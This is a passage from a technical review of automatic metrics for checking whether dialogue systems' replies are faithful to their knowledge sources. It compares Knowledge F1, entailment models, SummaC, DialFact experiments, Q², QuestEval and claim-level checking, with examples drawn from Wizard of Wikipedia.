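KF1 always compares the reply with the gold source, even if the chatbot retrieved something else. In one test conversation about Elvis Presley, the apprentice asked for the other speaker's favourite song. The wizard answered "Hound Dog" and added that a grandfather had heard Elvis sing it in Memphis. A retrieval model answered "Heartbreak Hotel" and said that it came out in 1956 and reached number one in the United States.

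Shuster and colleagues highlighted the false statements in such examples and found none in this reply. But if the wizard had clicked on a sentence about "Hound Dog", the reply would get a low KF1 because it would share few words with that sentence. The model would lose points for picking a different song, even though it answered the question and may have reported its own passage accurately. Plain BART named "Love Me Do" as its favourite and wrongly dated it to 1999.

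The five passages retrieved by the standard retrieval model contained the gold sentence in only 36.8% of turns on familiar topics and 33.7% on new ones. In roughly two turns out of three, KF1 therefore compared the reply with a sentence that wasn't in the retrieved text. Some of those passages surely contained the same facts in other words, but many would have been about something else.

KF1 therefore depends on the search program as well as on the model that writes the reply. When Shuster and colleagues restricted the search to the opening paragraphs of about 3,000 articles on the dataset's topics, KF1 on new topics rose from 22.7 to 26.3. The easier search alone could explain that rise, even if the model was no more faithful to its passages than before.

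Shuster and colleagues introduced KF1 to capture whether a model uses the knowledge that the human speaker judged relevant, so it makes sense to penalise a model that retrieves the wrong passage. But KF1 can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of faithfulness. Comparing the reply with the retrieved passages would measure faithfulness better, though a chatbot could then get a perfect score by reciting an irrelevant passage.

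### Knowledge F1 against human ratings

Shuster and colleagues also had researchers from their own laboratory rate 100 replies per model, taken from conversations on new topics in Wizard of Wikipedia. The raters saw the conversation, the human reply, the gold source, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the model's reply.

One of the four questions was whether some of the reply was "factually incorrect". Shuster and colleagues count a yes as a hallucination, so they use the word to mean false rather than unsupported. The reply about "Heartbreak Hotel" would pass if it is true, regardless of which sentence the wizard had clicked on.

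Plain BART made factual errors in 68.2% of its replies, while the eight retrieval models made them in 7.9% to 21.5%. The share of replies with some correct knowledge rose from 34.1% for plain BART to between 81.4% and 97.7% for the retrieval models. A reply can count in both groups if it contains both a true statement and a false one.

The raters could probably recognise plain BART's replies because they came without a retrieved passage, and this may have biased their judgements. But such a bias is very unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 percentage points. On this dataset, retrieval clearly reduced false statements in models of that generation.

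The retrieval models all used BART to write replies but differed in how they combined the passages. RAG-Sequence works through each passage separately and combines the results. RAG-Token can draw on a different passage for every word. FiD-RAG reads all the passages together while writing, and the two RAG-Turn models search separately for different turns of the conversation. The table lists them by KF1.

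| Model | Passages | KF1 | Replies with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 25.5 | 7.9% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 24.6 | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token with re-ranked passages | 5 | 24.4 | 20.9% |
| RAG-Turn, combining passages and then turns | 5 | 24.3 | 15.6% |
| RAG-Turn, treating each turn on its own | 5 | 23.3 | 21.0% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 22.7 | 17.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 22.3 | 19.8% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.1 | 21.5% |
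| BART without retrieval | 0 | 15.0 | 68.2% |

The KF1 scores for the retrieval models come from the validation conversations on new topics, while the ratings and plain BART's KF1 come from the test conversations. In another experiment, Shuster and colleagues report a score of 27.5 for FiD-RAG with five passages, which would also rank it first.

KF1 ranks plain BART last, as the raters did, and its top two models are also the raters' top two. The rankings differ for the models in between. RAG-Token with re-ranking is third by KF1 but sixth by factual errors, and the second RAG-Turn model is fifth by KF1 but seventh by factual errors. Of the 28 pairs of retrieval models, KF1 ranks 23 in the same order as the raters and five in the opposite order.

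The sample is too small to show whether those five pairs are mistakes. If a model's true error rate is 20%, a sample of 100 replies gives a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 4 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is nearly 6. The error rates in all five pairs differ by less than that.

Some larger differences are more informative. FiD-RAG made errors in 7.9% of replies when given five passages and 19.8% when given 25, a gap of about two and a half standard errors, and its KF1 fell. Ordinary F1 rose slightly on the validation conversations, so KF1 was the better indicator of errors here. However, RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token with re-ranking have almost the same KF1, even though RAG-Token made errors about twice as often.

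An appendix to the paper gives Pearson correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The appendix covers the three word-overlap scores and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the human reply.

| Score | Correlation with factual errors | With correct knowledge | With engagingness |
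|---|---|---|---|
| KF1 | −0.95 | 0.94 | −0.66 |
| Rare F1 | −0.84 | 0.87 | −0.40 |
| Ordinary F1 | −0.55 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Perplexity | 0.89 | −0.82 | 0.60 |

The correlation of −0.95 between KF1 and factual errors depends heavily on one of the nine models, plain BART, which is far from all the others on both measures. Recalculating from the table of models gives −0.95 with plain BART and about −0.72 without it. The second figure is still respectable, but very uncertain with only eight models. Much of the −0.95 therefore reflects the difference between having a source and not having one.

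All nine models also wrote their replies with BART, so they probably copied and rephrased to a similar degree, which is the most favourable situation for KF1. The correlations don't establish that KF1 would correctly rank a model that copies against one that paraphrases. They also concern average scores, so they don't show whether KF1 can pick out any one model's false replies.

Shuster and colleagues nevertheless relied on KF1 in comparisons without human ratings. One compared three sizes of BlenderBot, a chatbot trained on online discussions. On new topics, KF1 fell from 21.3 for the smallest version to 18.7 for the largest, while ordinary F1 hardly changed. They suggest that the largest model relied on its conversational fluency instead of the source. KF1 could also have fallen because the larger model reworded its source more freely or added other true facts.

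Shuster and colleagues also tried replacing beam search, which looks for the most probable reply overall, with nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the most likely ones. For one FiD-RAG model, the change lowered KF1 from 27.8 to 23.5 but ordinary F1 only from 22.8 to 22.5. They took this as a sign of more hallucination. Random choices seem likely to introduce errors, but they also make the wording less predictable, and only human ratings could tell these effects apart.

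### Precision alone, and later uses

The simplest change to KF1 is to drop recall. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) proposes this under the name K-Precision, the share of the reply's words that occur in the source. The argument is that a good answer may use only a small part of a passage and shouldn't lose points for leaving out the rest. To test this, annotators judged whether gold passages fully supported 544 answers from four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Across individual answers, the rank correlation with these judgements was −0.10 for KF1, 0.50 for K-Precision and 0.55 for GPT-4 acting as a judge. These results are for question answering, and the gap between KF1 and K-Precision may well be smaller for Wizard of Wikipedia, where the gold source is a single sentence. K-Precision also keeps KF1's other weaknesses,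 giving 0.90 to the reversed claim about French cuisine and 0.25 to the faithful paraphrase.

Dropping recall, however, lets a chatbot score well by conveying very little. In 2026, *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* measured this with facts instead of words, using 7,253 cases from 150 races for which the complete set of relevant facts was known. The most precise model covered fewer than half of the relevant facts and came last by F1. Asking models to be thorough didn't close the gap. Leaving out half of the facts is a serious fault in a race report, but a chatbot answering one question usually has good reason to leave out most of its source. The case for including recall is therefore weaker in dialogue.

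By 2023, *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness* described KF1 as widely used for knowledge-grounded dialogue. Chiesurin and colleagues proposed a variant that year, K-F1++, which ignores words in the reply that already occur in the question or conversation. This removes some accidental overlap, but K-F1++ still had a slightly negative correlation (−0.06) with the judgements of the 544 answers.

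Not every later paper on these datasets reports KF1. *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025) scores replies to Wizard of Wikipedia with ordinary F1 and two other overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE, all computed against the human reply. On familiar topics, BART reached an F1 of 20.5, while a Llama model that retrieved text but wasn't tuned for the task got 17.1. BART most likely scored higher because it had learned to write like the dataset's crowdworkers. These scores measure resemblance to one human reply, so a table that lists only "F1" may contain no comparison with the source.

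*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) uses the name "Knowledge F1" for a different metric, which measures how well a language model applies the necessary knowledge in its reasoning. The paper reports a score of 85.7% for Llama 3 8B, which can't be compared with the 26.0 for BART with retrieval.

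## Can entailment models tell whether the source supports a reply?

Knowledge F1 gives the same score to a reply about French and Italian cuisine and to its reversal, because it ignores word order. An entailment model should be able to tell them apart. This classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Researchers call this task natural language inference, or NLI.

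To score faithfulness, researchers give an entailment model the source as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. The model returns three probabilities that add up to 1, and the probability of entailment is the score. The replies below are adapted from an example by Gupta and colleagues, in which the source gives Elvis Presley's date of death as August 16, 1977. The probabilities are invented, but a good model would return similar ones.

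| Reply | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He died on August 16, 1977" | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "He died on August 25, 1988" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| "Most people in Russia see him as an idol" | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the first reply passes, which is correct. Entailment scores don't penalize a short reply for leaving out most of the source. "He was raised in Compton, California" had a Knowledge F1 of only 0.20, but its source clearly entails it.

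An entailment model's probabilities can be far too confident. *BiCon-Gate* uses an entailment model to check its rewritten claims, and divides the model's raw scores by 4.96 so that its probabilities fit DialFact's validation data. With only two labels, that correction would lower a probability of 0.99 to about 0.72.

### Why "neutral" causes trouble in dialogue

The claim about Russia is neutral because the source doesn't mention Russia. "I love his voice" and "Good question!" are neutral too, so all three score near zero. A developer who uses this score to catch invented facts will therefore also flag opinions and small talk.

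Scoring replies by how unlikely they are to contradict the source doesn't solve the problem, because the claim about Russia would pass along with the opinion and the small talk. The model gives all three the same label, so its output can't be used to tell them apart.

Many checkers deliberately group neutral content with contradictions. *FactCG* (2025), for instance, defines a claim as ungrounded if it conflicts with the document or can't be verified against it. This rule is reasonable for summaries, where nearly every sentence should report something from the document. In dialogue, it is open to Lewis and colleagues' objection that opinions shouldn't be counted as hallucinations.

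One possible remedy is to remove replies without checkable facts before scoring the rest. Gupta and colleagues tried to identify such replies in DialFact from their word overlap with the evidence and the neutral probability from an entailment model. Together, these signals classified 82.8% of the test replies correctly. But labelling every reply checkable would have been correct 88.2% of the time, because only 1,389 of the 11,809 replies had no checkable fact. F1 for finding the uncheckable replies was 39.1, compared with 19.2 for random guessing. These were simple baselines, and a classifier trained for the purpose might do much better.

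### Whole texts, single sentences and averages

A reply can contain several claims, and a model that reads everything at once may miss the one that is wrong. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary. The article doesn't support the summary's third sentence, but a model that read both texts whole gave a 0.91 probability of entailment.

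Their solution was to run the model on every pair of one article sentence and one summary sentence. Each cell below is the probability that the first entails the second.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
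| **Maximum** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The maximum in each column is the article's best support for that summary sentence. The simpler version of SummaC averages the maxima, which gives 0.67 here. The unsupported sentence is easy to see in the matrix, but averaging partly hides it, and a threshold of 0.5 would pass the summary. The effect grows with the summary's length. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89.

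Taking the minimum instead of the average would give 0.04 in both cases. But Laban and colleagues found that the minimum did worse on six sets of news summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8% against 72.1% for the average. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful texts that a method passes and the share of unfaithful texts that it rejects, so chance is 50%. The minimum probably did worse because entailment models make mistakes, and a single mistake can then be enough to reject a faithful text. If a model passes each faithful sentence 95% of the time, independently, it passes a faithful ten-sentence text only 60% of the time. It passes a faithful two-sentence reply 90% of the time, so the minimum might wrongly reject fewer faithful texts in dialogue.

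Personal remarks are a bigger obstacle when each sentence is scored separately. For example, dodecaDialogue gave the reply "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." If the first sentence scored 0.02 and the second 0.97, the average would be about 0.50 and the minimum 0.02, although the Q² annotators considered the reply faithful. Splitting the reply also separates "it" in the second sentence from "purple", the word it refers to.

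*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) combines scores more strictly. A language model first breaks the text into claims. Each claim's score is its highest entailment probability anywhere in the source minus its highest contradiction probability. If any claim scores zero or less, the method flags the whole text. Otherwise, the hallucination score is one minus the geometric mean of the claim scores, and a single low claim score pulls that mean down sharply. With the scores above and no sign of contradiction, the purple reply would get a hallucination score of 1 − √(0.02 × 0.97) = 0.86, over the method's threshold of 0.5. The rule suits an auditor looking for any unsupported statement, but it would flag a lot of ordinary conversation.

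Splitting the source is also risky, because a claim may depend on two sentences that end up in different pieces. For example, the reply about George Harrison's age needs both his date of birth and the album's release date. Oukelmoun and colleagues reduce this risk by cutting the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and searching all 31 for support. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the gold source is usually one sentence, so there is little to split.

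### What the training data teaches

Entailment models learn from labelled pairs of texts, and the choice of pairs affects their accuracy. Laban and colleagues compared large models trained on different datasets, using the average of the maxima. A model trained on SNLI, a set of image captions, reached a balanced accuracy of 66.6%. One trained on MNLI, a more varied collection, reached 70.9%. Adding VitaminC, which pairs Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, raised this to 72.1%. VitaminC also made splitting texts into sentences less important. With MNLI alone, splitting raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%, but with VitaminC included it was 72.1% either way.

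Entailment models trained on image captions do poorly on conversation. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) tested a model trained on SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, on sentences from chats. It got 47.0% right, compared with 90.0% for the same type of model trained on chat sentences. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 35.0%.

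The Dialogue NLI dataset has 310,110 training pairs. It comes from conversations in which each speaker plays a character described in a few sentences, such as "I have a pet dog". Annotators reduced each description sentence to a triple like (i, have_pet, dog), and a program matched many of the chat messages to the triples. Two sentences with the same triple are labeled as entailment. Swapping "short" for "tall", or three sisters for four, produces a contradiction. Messages with no triple, such as "how are you today?", are automatically labeled neutral.

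Dialogue NLI was designed to stop chatbots from contradicting their own characters. On one test set, reranking candidate replies with the model cut the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the character from 32.5% to 9.0%. But Welleck and colleagues also count two lines as contradictory if the same person is unlikely to say both, such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. This definition suits characters but is too loose for faithfulness, since an encyclopedia can report two facts about a person that seem unlikely to go together. *MoCoRP* (2025), a paper on chatbots with personas, still lists Dialogue NLI as a resource for consistency, along with DECODE, a dataset for detecting contradictions in dialogue.

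### DialFact's experiments

Gupta and colleagues tested whether entailment models could label the claims in DialFact as supported, refuted or "not enough information". They used DialFact only for validation and testing.

They also built a training set, AugWoW, from Wizard of Wikipedia. Its 46,934 supported claims are wizards' replies paired with the sentences the wizards had clicked. A word-overlap filter had removed replies that seemed to contain no checkable facts. Negating the supported claims or swapping names and adjectives in them gave 38,895 refuted claims. Another 40,000 claims, labelled "not enough information", came from pairing replies with unrelated evidence or generating replies from it. No person checked these labels. The "supported" labels depend on wizards having stuck to their sources, and the AIS annotators found that they often didn't, though many of those failures may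 have been personal remarks.

The table shows accuracy on the test set. "Found evidence" means a program searched Wikipedia and selected up to five sentences. In the last column, Gupta and colleagues merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into one label, which makes the task closer to a test of faithfulness. The bottom row is calculated from the label counts.

| Training data | Three labels, correct evidence | Three labels, found evidence | Two labels, correct evidence |
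|---|---|---|---|
| AugWoW, after Colloquial | 69.2% | 51.6% | 80.6% |
| Colloquial (fact-checking claims reworded as chat) | 63.5% | 48.1% | 76.8% |
| Colloquial, with a model built to resolve pronouns | 61.4% | 47.6% | 72.3% |
| VitaminC and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset | 57.6% | 46.2% | 76.2% |
| Dialogue NLI | 43.3% | 39.1% | 48.1% |
| DECODE | 37.8% | 35.3% | 65.4% |
| None (always the most common label) | 33.4% | 33.4% | 66.6% |

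Training on dialogue didn't help if the dialogue was about something else. With two labels, the Dialogue NLI model did much worse than a program that rejects everything. The VitaminC model was trained only on written text, but it was trained to compare claims with evidence, which is what this task requires. DECODE has only two labels, so it is at a disadvantage when the test uses three.

AugWoW's lead over the next-best model was larger on claims written by people (74.2% against 66.4%) than on generated ones (63.9% against 61.3%). Two possible biases in the generated claims, which made up half of the test set, therefore don't explain its lead. Some of the techniques that produced these claims also produced AugWoW's training claims, and the generated test claims tended to be ones that had confused models like its rivals.

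Finding the evidence was harder than judging it. AugWoW scored nearly 18 points lower when it relied on the search program than when it was given the correct evidence. A larger version did slightly better with the correct evidence, at 70.9%, but fell to 45.8% with found evidence. Faithfulness scoring doesn't require this search when the chatbot's source is known.

Removing the last two messages of the conversation lowered AugWoW's accuracy with correct evidence only from 69.2% to 68.1%, although many claims contain pronouns. Perhaps the evidence usually made the subject obvious, or the model couldn't use the earlier messages.

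Some errors resemble those of Knowledge F1. One reply merged the two sports of biathlon into "the cross country ski race", although the evidence mentions both skiing and rifle shooting. Three of the six models labelled the reply as supported, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the words it shares with the evidence. Opinions also caused errors. Four models labelled the supported reply about Dave Grohl's band as refuted, apparently because of the words "not one of his best groups".

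Instead of training a model on dialogue, researchers can rewrite replies to look more like ordinary claims. Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023), in *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue*, report that a standard fact-checking model with adapted retrieval and rewritten input can compete with models trained on dialogue. They also found that training on dialogue made models worse at checking stand-alone claims. But *BiCon-Gate* cites their finding that simply replacing pronouns helped to find the right documents but lowered verification accuracy from 44.1% to 42.7%, because a wrong replacement changes what the reply claims. *BiCon-Gate* therefore keeps a rewrite only if an entailment model, run in both directions, and a similarity score indicate that the meaning is unchanged.

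### Newer checkers on old conversations

More recent models score considerably higher on some of the same data. *Granite Guardian* (2024) presents IBM classifiers that output yes or no for whether a text carries a given risk, such as being unsupported by its source. Their training data for this task includes SNLI and MNLI. On DialFact, the 8-billion-parameter version reached a ROC AUC of 94.6%, compared with 77.7% for an older entailment model with 11 billion parameters. On the Q² labels, the scores were 91.3% and 72.7%. The newer model was slightly worse on BEGIN. All three datasets date from 2021, and none contains replies from a current chatbot.

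A small model can still do poorly on newer data. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tested an entailment model with 184 million parameters on 2,000 dialogue replies from HaluEval, a 2023 collection for which ChatGPT wrote the unfaithful replies on request. The model's ROC AUC was 71.3%. It caught 78% of the unfaithful replies, but 40% of the replies it flagged were faithful.

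In this data, ChatGPT's unfaithful replies tended to share more words with the source than the faithful replies did, so Faujdar and Kadvani treated high overlap as a sign of hallucination. This gave a ROC AUC of 61.2%. Treating high overlap as a sign of faithfulness, as is normal, would have given 38.8%, which is worse than chance. Their best result, 74.9%, came from combining entailment with a similarity score, where they again treated high values as a sign of hallucination. The 3.6 points gained by adding that score may therefore depend on how ChatGPT wrote the errors, and the combination could penalise a chatbot that faithfully copies its source.

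Many other recent results don't cover knowledge-grounded dialogue. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets that includes meeting and interview summaries, as well as answers based on retrieved text, but none of the dialogue datasets discussed here. The dialogue test by Oukelmoun and colleagues also uses summaries of conversations. In such summaries, the conversation is the source and the checker reads ordinary prose, so a good score doesn't show that it can handle a chatty reply.

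## How does scoring by questions and answers work?

Question-based scoring breaks a reply into separate facts, whereas an entailment model usually processes the whole reply at once, including any opinions. A program writes questions about the reply, looks for the answers in the source, and checks whether they match what the reply says. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) used this idea to build a metric for summaries in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. If a summary is faithful, a question about it should get similar answers from the summary and its source. Honovich and colleagues adapted the method to dialogue in 2021 as Q².

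### The steps of Q²

1. A language-processing library called spaCy marks the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. For each marked phrase, a T5 model writes five questions that the phrase should answer.
3. A second model tries to answer each question from the reply alone. Q² discards the question unless the answer is exactly the marked phrase. It also discards questions that have "I" or "you" as their subject or contain "my" or "your", since these are probably about the speaker. From the questions left for each phrase, it keeps the one that T5 ranked highest.
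4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the source. It can also report that the source has no answer.
5. Q² compares the two answers to each question and gives the question a score between 0 and 1.
6. The average of these scores is the score for the reply.

| Comparison of the two answers | Score |
|---|---|
| They are identical | 1 |
| The source's answer entails the reply's answer | 1 |
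| The entailment model returns "neutral" | Word F1 between the answers |
| They contradict each other | 0 |
| The source has no answer | 0 |

The earlier metric for summaries compared answers by word F1 alone. If the question is where the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed, and the answer is "LA" in the reply and "Los Angeles" in the source, word F1 is 0 because the answers share no words. Q² puts the question in front of each answer and gives both texts to an entailment model, which can detect that they mean the same thing.

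When no question survives the third step, Q² runs the entailment model on the whole reply and the source, and gives a score of 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The paper describes the reply as the premise in one passage and the source as the premise in another. The order matters because a long source can entail a short reply without the reply entailing the source.

### Coffee, pandas and a favourite colour

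In an example from Honovich and colleagues, the source describes coffee as "slightly acidic" and mentions its stimulating effect on humans. The chatbot replied, "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans." Q² selected "coffee" from the reply and generated the question "What is very acidic?". The source has no answer to this question, so it scored 0.

The wrong word in this reply is "very", which isn't part of a name or noun phrase, so Q² doesn't generate a question about how acidic coffee is. It detected the exaggeration only because the question it did generate repeated "very" and the answering model distinguished "slightly acidic" from "very acidic". If the model had answered "coffee", the question would have scored 1.

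As with SummaC, averaging can hide the error. Suppose Q² also kept questions about "stimulating effects" and "humans", and the answers found in the source matched the reply for both. The average would be 0.67, and the reply would pass at a threshold of 0.5. *TRUE* reports a similar failure on a news summary with one subtle error, where most questions had the same answer in the summary and the article.

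Q² also caught an error that word overlap would have rewarded. The source was "The giant panda is a conservation reliant vulnerable species", and the chatbot claimed that pandas are "reliant on vulnerable species". The question "What are they reliant on?" had the answer "vulnerable species" in the reply but "conservation" in the source, so the score was 0.

Opinions can still lower the score of a faithful reply, such as dodecaDialogue's "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue". For one of its two valid questions, "What is purple?", the reply's answer was "my favorite color", which doesn't match anything in the source. The filter for personal questions missed this one because "my" was in the answer, not the question.

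Honovich and colleagues don't give the reply's final score, but whether it passes could depend on the entailment model. For example, the other question might score 1, and the source's answer to "What is purple?" might be "a color intermediate between blue and red". If the model labels the two answers contradictory, the average is 0.50 and Q² rejects the reply. If it labels them neutral, Q² uses their word F1, which is 0.22 because they share only the word "color". The average is then 0.61, and the reply passes.

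The filter seems to have had a small effect overall. When Honovich and colleagues removed it from a simpler version of Q² that wrote one question per phrase, the average score of dodecaDialogue's faithful replies fell from 0.700 to 0.675, and that of MemNet's from 0.729 to 0.719. The effect might be larger in ordinary conversation, which contains more small talk than the labelled replies.

### How often Q² is right about a single reply

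In a test on equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful replies from their dataset, Honovich and colleagues counted a reply as unfaithful if it scored 0.5 or less.

| Method | Accuracy | Unfaithful replies caught | Faithful replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 77.3% | 86.7% | 67.9% |
| Q² with word F1 in place of entailment | 73.1% | 91.0% | 55.2% |
| Entailment model alone | 65.3% | 83.7% | 46.8% |

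The entailment step helped mainly by recognising paraphrases. With it, Q² accepted many more faithful replies, but also a few more unfaithful ones. The step raised the average score of faithful replies more for dodecaDialogue (from 0.52 to 0.70) than for MemNet (from 0.66 to 0.76), whose faithful replies shared more words with their sources.

Q² still flagged almost a third of the faithful replies as unfaithful, which would be a serious problem in everyday use. If 20 of a chatbot's 100 replies were unfaithful and these rates held, Q² would flag about 17 of them along with 26 faithful ones, so only about 40% of its flags would be correct. But Honovich and colleagues chose the threshold arbitrarily, and a tuned one might do better.

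Part of the difficulty is that Q² kept only about 2.2 questions per reply to average over. A reply with two questions fails if one scores 0, because its average can't exceed 0.5, while a reply with three can still reach 0.67 and pass. The verdict can therefore depend on how many usable noun phrases a reply contains.

The 65.3% for entailment alone is a weak baseline, because the model was trained on SNLI's image captions and the threshold rejected every reply classed as neutral. *TRUE* tested entailment and question answering with much larger models and found that their average scores across its datasets were almost equal.

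Changing the models inside Q² also changes its scores. The average score for dodecaDialogue's faithful replies was 0.70, but it fell to 0.60 with a smaller question-writing model and rose to 0.71 with a smaller answering model. The gap between faithful and unfaithful replies stayed roughly the same, but two papers that use different versions of Q² could report quite different scores for the same chatbot.

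Unlike Knowledge F1, Q² gives a reply almost no credit for being on the right topic. When Honovich and colleagues replaced each source with one from another turn of the same conversation, the average score was 0.02, and with sources from other conversations it was 0.

Q² was slow, though. Scoring 150 replies on four processors without a graphics card took 1.5 to 2 hours, or 36 to 48 seconds per reply. That is at least half the time a trained AIS annotator needed. Faster hardware would help, but Q² still has to run several models in sequence for each reply.

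### Topical-Chat and Dialogue NLI

Honovich and colleagues also compared Q² with human ratings of 260 Topical-Chat replies. The raters judged whether each reply used the supplied knowledge, which isn't the same as reporting it faithfully. The main baseline was USR, a set of dialogue metrics built on a pretrained language model.

| Metric | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
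| Q² | 0.458 | 0.470 |
| USR, best result | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Q² without entailment | 0.393 | 0.411 |
| METEOR, a word-matching score | 0.391 | 0.333 |

A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. Honovich and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement, but their Spearman lead over USR is only 0.011, and the standard error of such a correlation with 260 replies is about 0.05. The Pearson gap is more convincing. The USR results also appear to cover all 60 original conversation contexts, whereas Honovich and colleagues left out eight in which no knowledge was used.

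The task on Dialogue NLI was to decide whether a chat message followed from a description of the speaker or from an earlier message. Q² was right 74.5% of the time, against 67.4% for its entailment model alone. Honovich and colleagues merged "neutral" with "contradiction" for this test, and each of the three original labels covers about a third of the test set, so always answering "inconsistent" would score roughly 65%. They also switched off the filter for personal questions, because nearly all these messages are personal, and lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 after tuning it on separate data. A threshold that works on one dataset may therefore be far off on another.

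### Replies without usable questions

Honovich and colleagues were left with no valid question for 6 to 8% of the replies they had selected, compared with about 20% of randomly chosen replies. They attribute the higher rate among random replies to small talk, which contains little to ask about.

In ordinary conversation, Q² would therefore score about one reply in five with its fallback, the weakest of the three methods in the accuracy table. The fallback would probably label "Hi, how are you?" neutral and give it 0.5, which counts as unfaithful at that threshold. The reported accuracy of 77.3% may well be too high an estimate for unselected conversation.

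Questions that contain pronouns also often fail the filter. One reply began, "he won an album of his own in 2015", and only the earlier conversation shows who "he" is. Q² writes its questions from the reply alone, so they keep the pronoun. In the panda example, "they" caused no problem, presumably because the source was only about pandas. Honovich and colleagues found in preliminary tests that replacing pronouns with names produced valid questions for more replies, but they left this for future work.

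### A low score doesn't locate the error

Honovich and colleagues list interpretability as a major advantage of Q². A developer can read the questions and both sets of answers to see why a reply scored badly. But when a question scores 0, the phrase it marks isn't always the error. In the coffee example, the marked phrase was "coffee", which was correct.

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested two other question-based metrics for this problem on news summaries. Both were worse at finding the unsupported phrases than a simple program that checked whether each important word occurred in the source. One summary correctly said that someone collects matchbox labels but added "for the past 15 years", which wasn't in the article. The question generated to check "matchbox labels" was "What have I been collecting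 for 15 years?". An accurate answering model should find no answer to this in the article, and the metric then marks "matchbox labels" as the error.

Kamoi and colleagues found that such inherited errors were common. In one set of unfaithful summaries, 93% of one metric's questions repeated information that wasn't in the source, compared with 45% for the other metric, whose questions were shorter. But very short questions can be too vague to answer, and questions written by people didn't solve the problem either. These metrics also examine only names and noun phrases, which left out about a quarter of the unsupported words.

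These results measure how well the metrics locate errors. The same metrics could still be fairly good at judging whether a whole summary is faithful, since an unanswerable question lowers the score no matter which phrase is marked as the error.

### QuestEval

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) generates questions from both the source and the summary. The questions from the summary measure precision, which is the average word F1 between the summary's answers and the source's. The questions from the source measure recall, which is how many of them the summary can answer. A separate model gives more weight to the kinds of questions that human-written summaries tend to answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On one set of news summaries, precision alone correlated better than the full score with human ratings of consistency (0.47 against 0.42), but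 worse with ratings of relevance (0.22 against 0.39).

In dialogue, recall would penalise short replies, as it does in Knowledge F1. A fully supported reply that answered only 20% of the source's questions would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and a final score of 0.33. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) warn in *QAFactEval* that generating questions from the source may conflate faithfulness with relevance, and their own metric generates questions only from the summary. They found that its accuracy depended heavily on the question generator and on detecting unanswerable questions. By choosing these parts carefully, they improved on earlier question-based metrics by 14% on average across six sets of summaries.

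### The move to checking claims directly

By 2025 and 2026, researchers more often checked claims directly than wrote questions about them. *TriQua* (2026) describes splitting a text into claims and verifying each one as the general approach to evaluating factuality, and traces it to FActScore, a metric from 2023. For the coffee reply, a language model would list two claims, that coffee is very acidic and that it has stimulating effects on humans. A model would then reject the first and accept the second. This method doesn't require writing questions or comparing answers, which probably helped it spread once language models could list and check claims reliably.

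*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) uses a language model to extract the claims in each answer about AI policy, then scores the answer by the percentage of claims the model can infer from the retrieved text. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) runs a small checking model called MiniCheck on every statement and averages the results. For dialogue, Lewis and colleagues compare their claim-based metric with FActScore and an LLM judge but mention Q² only as related work, so their comparison doesn't show whether claim checking beats Q² on the same replies.

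Question-based scoring is still used. *QFS-Composer* (2026), which concerns summaries in low-resource languages, uses both QuestEval and the 2020 metric by Wang and colleagues. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) has a language model write questions about an explanation and then decide whether the explanation can answer them. Because that test compares the explanation with itself, it can't show whether a separate source supports the explanation.

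Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*. They break a text into very small question-answer pairs, such as "Who died? A man" and "How someone died? from measles", and check each pair against the source as if it were a claim. In this example, the article confirmed the death but not the cause. The single claim "The man died of measles" would fail without showing which part was unsupported, and Q² generated questions that took the measles for granted.

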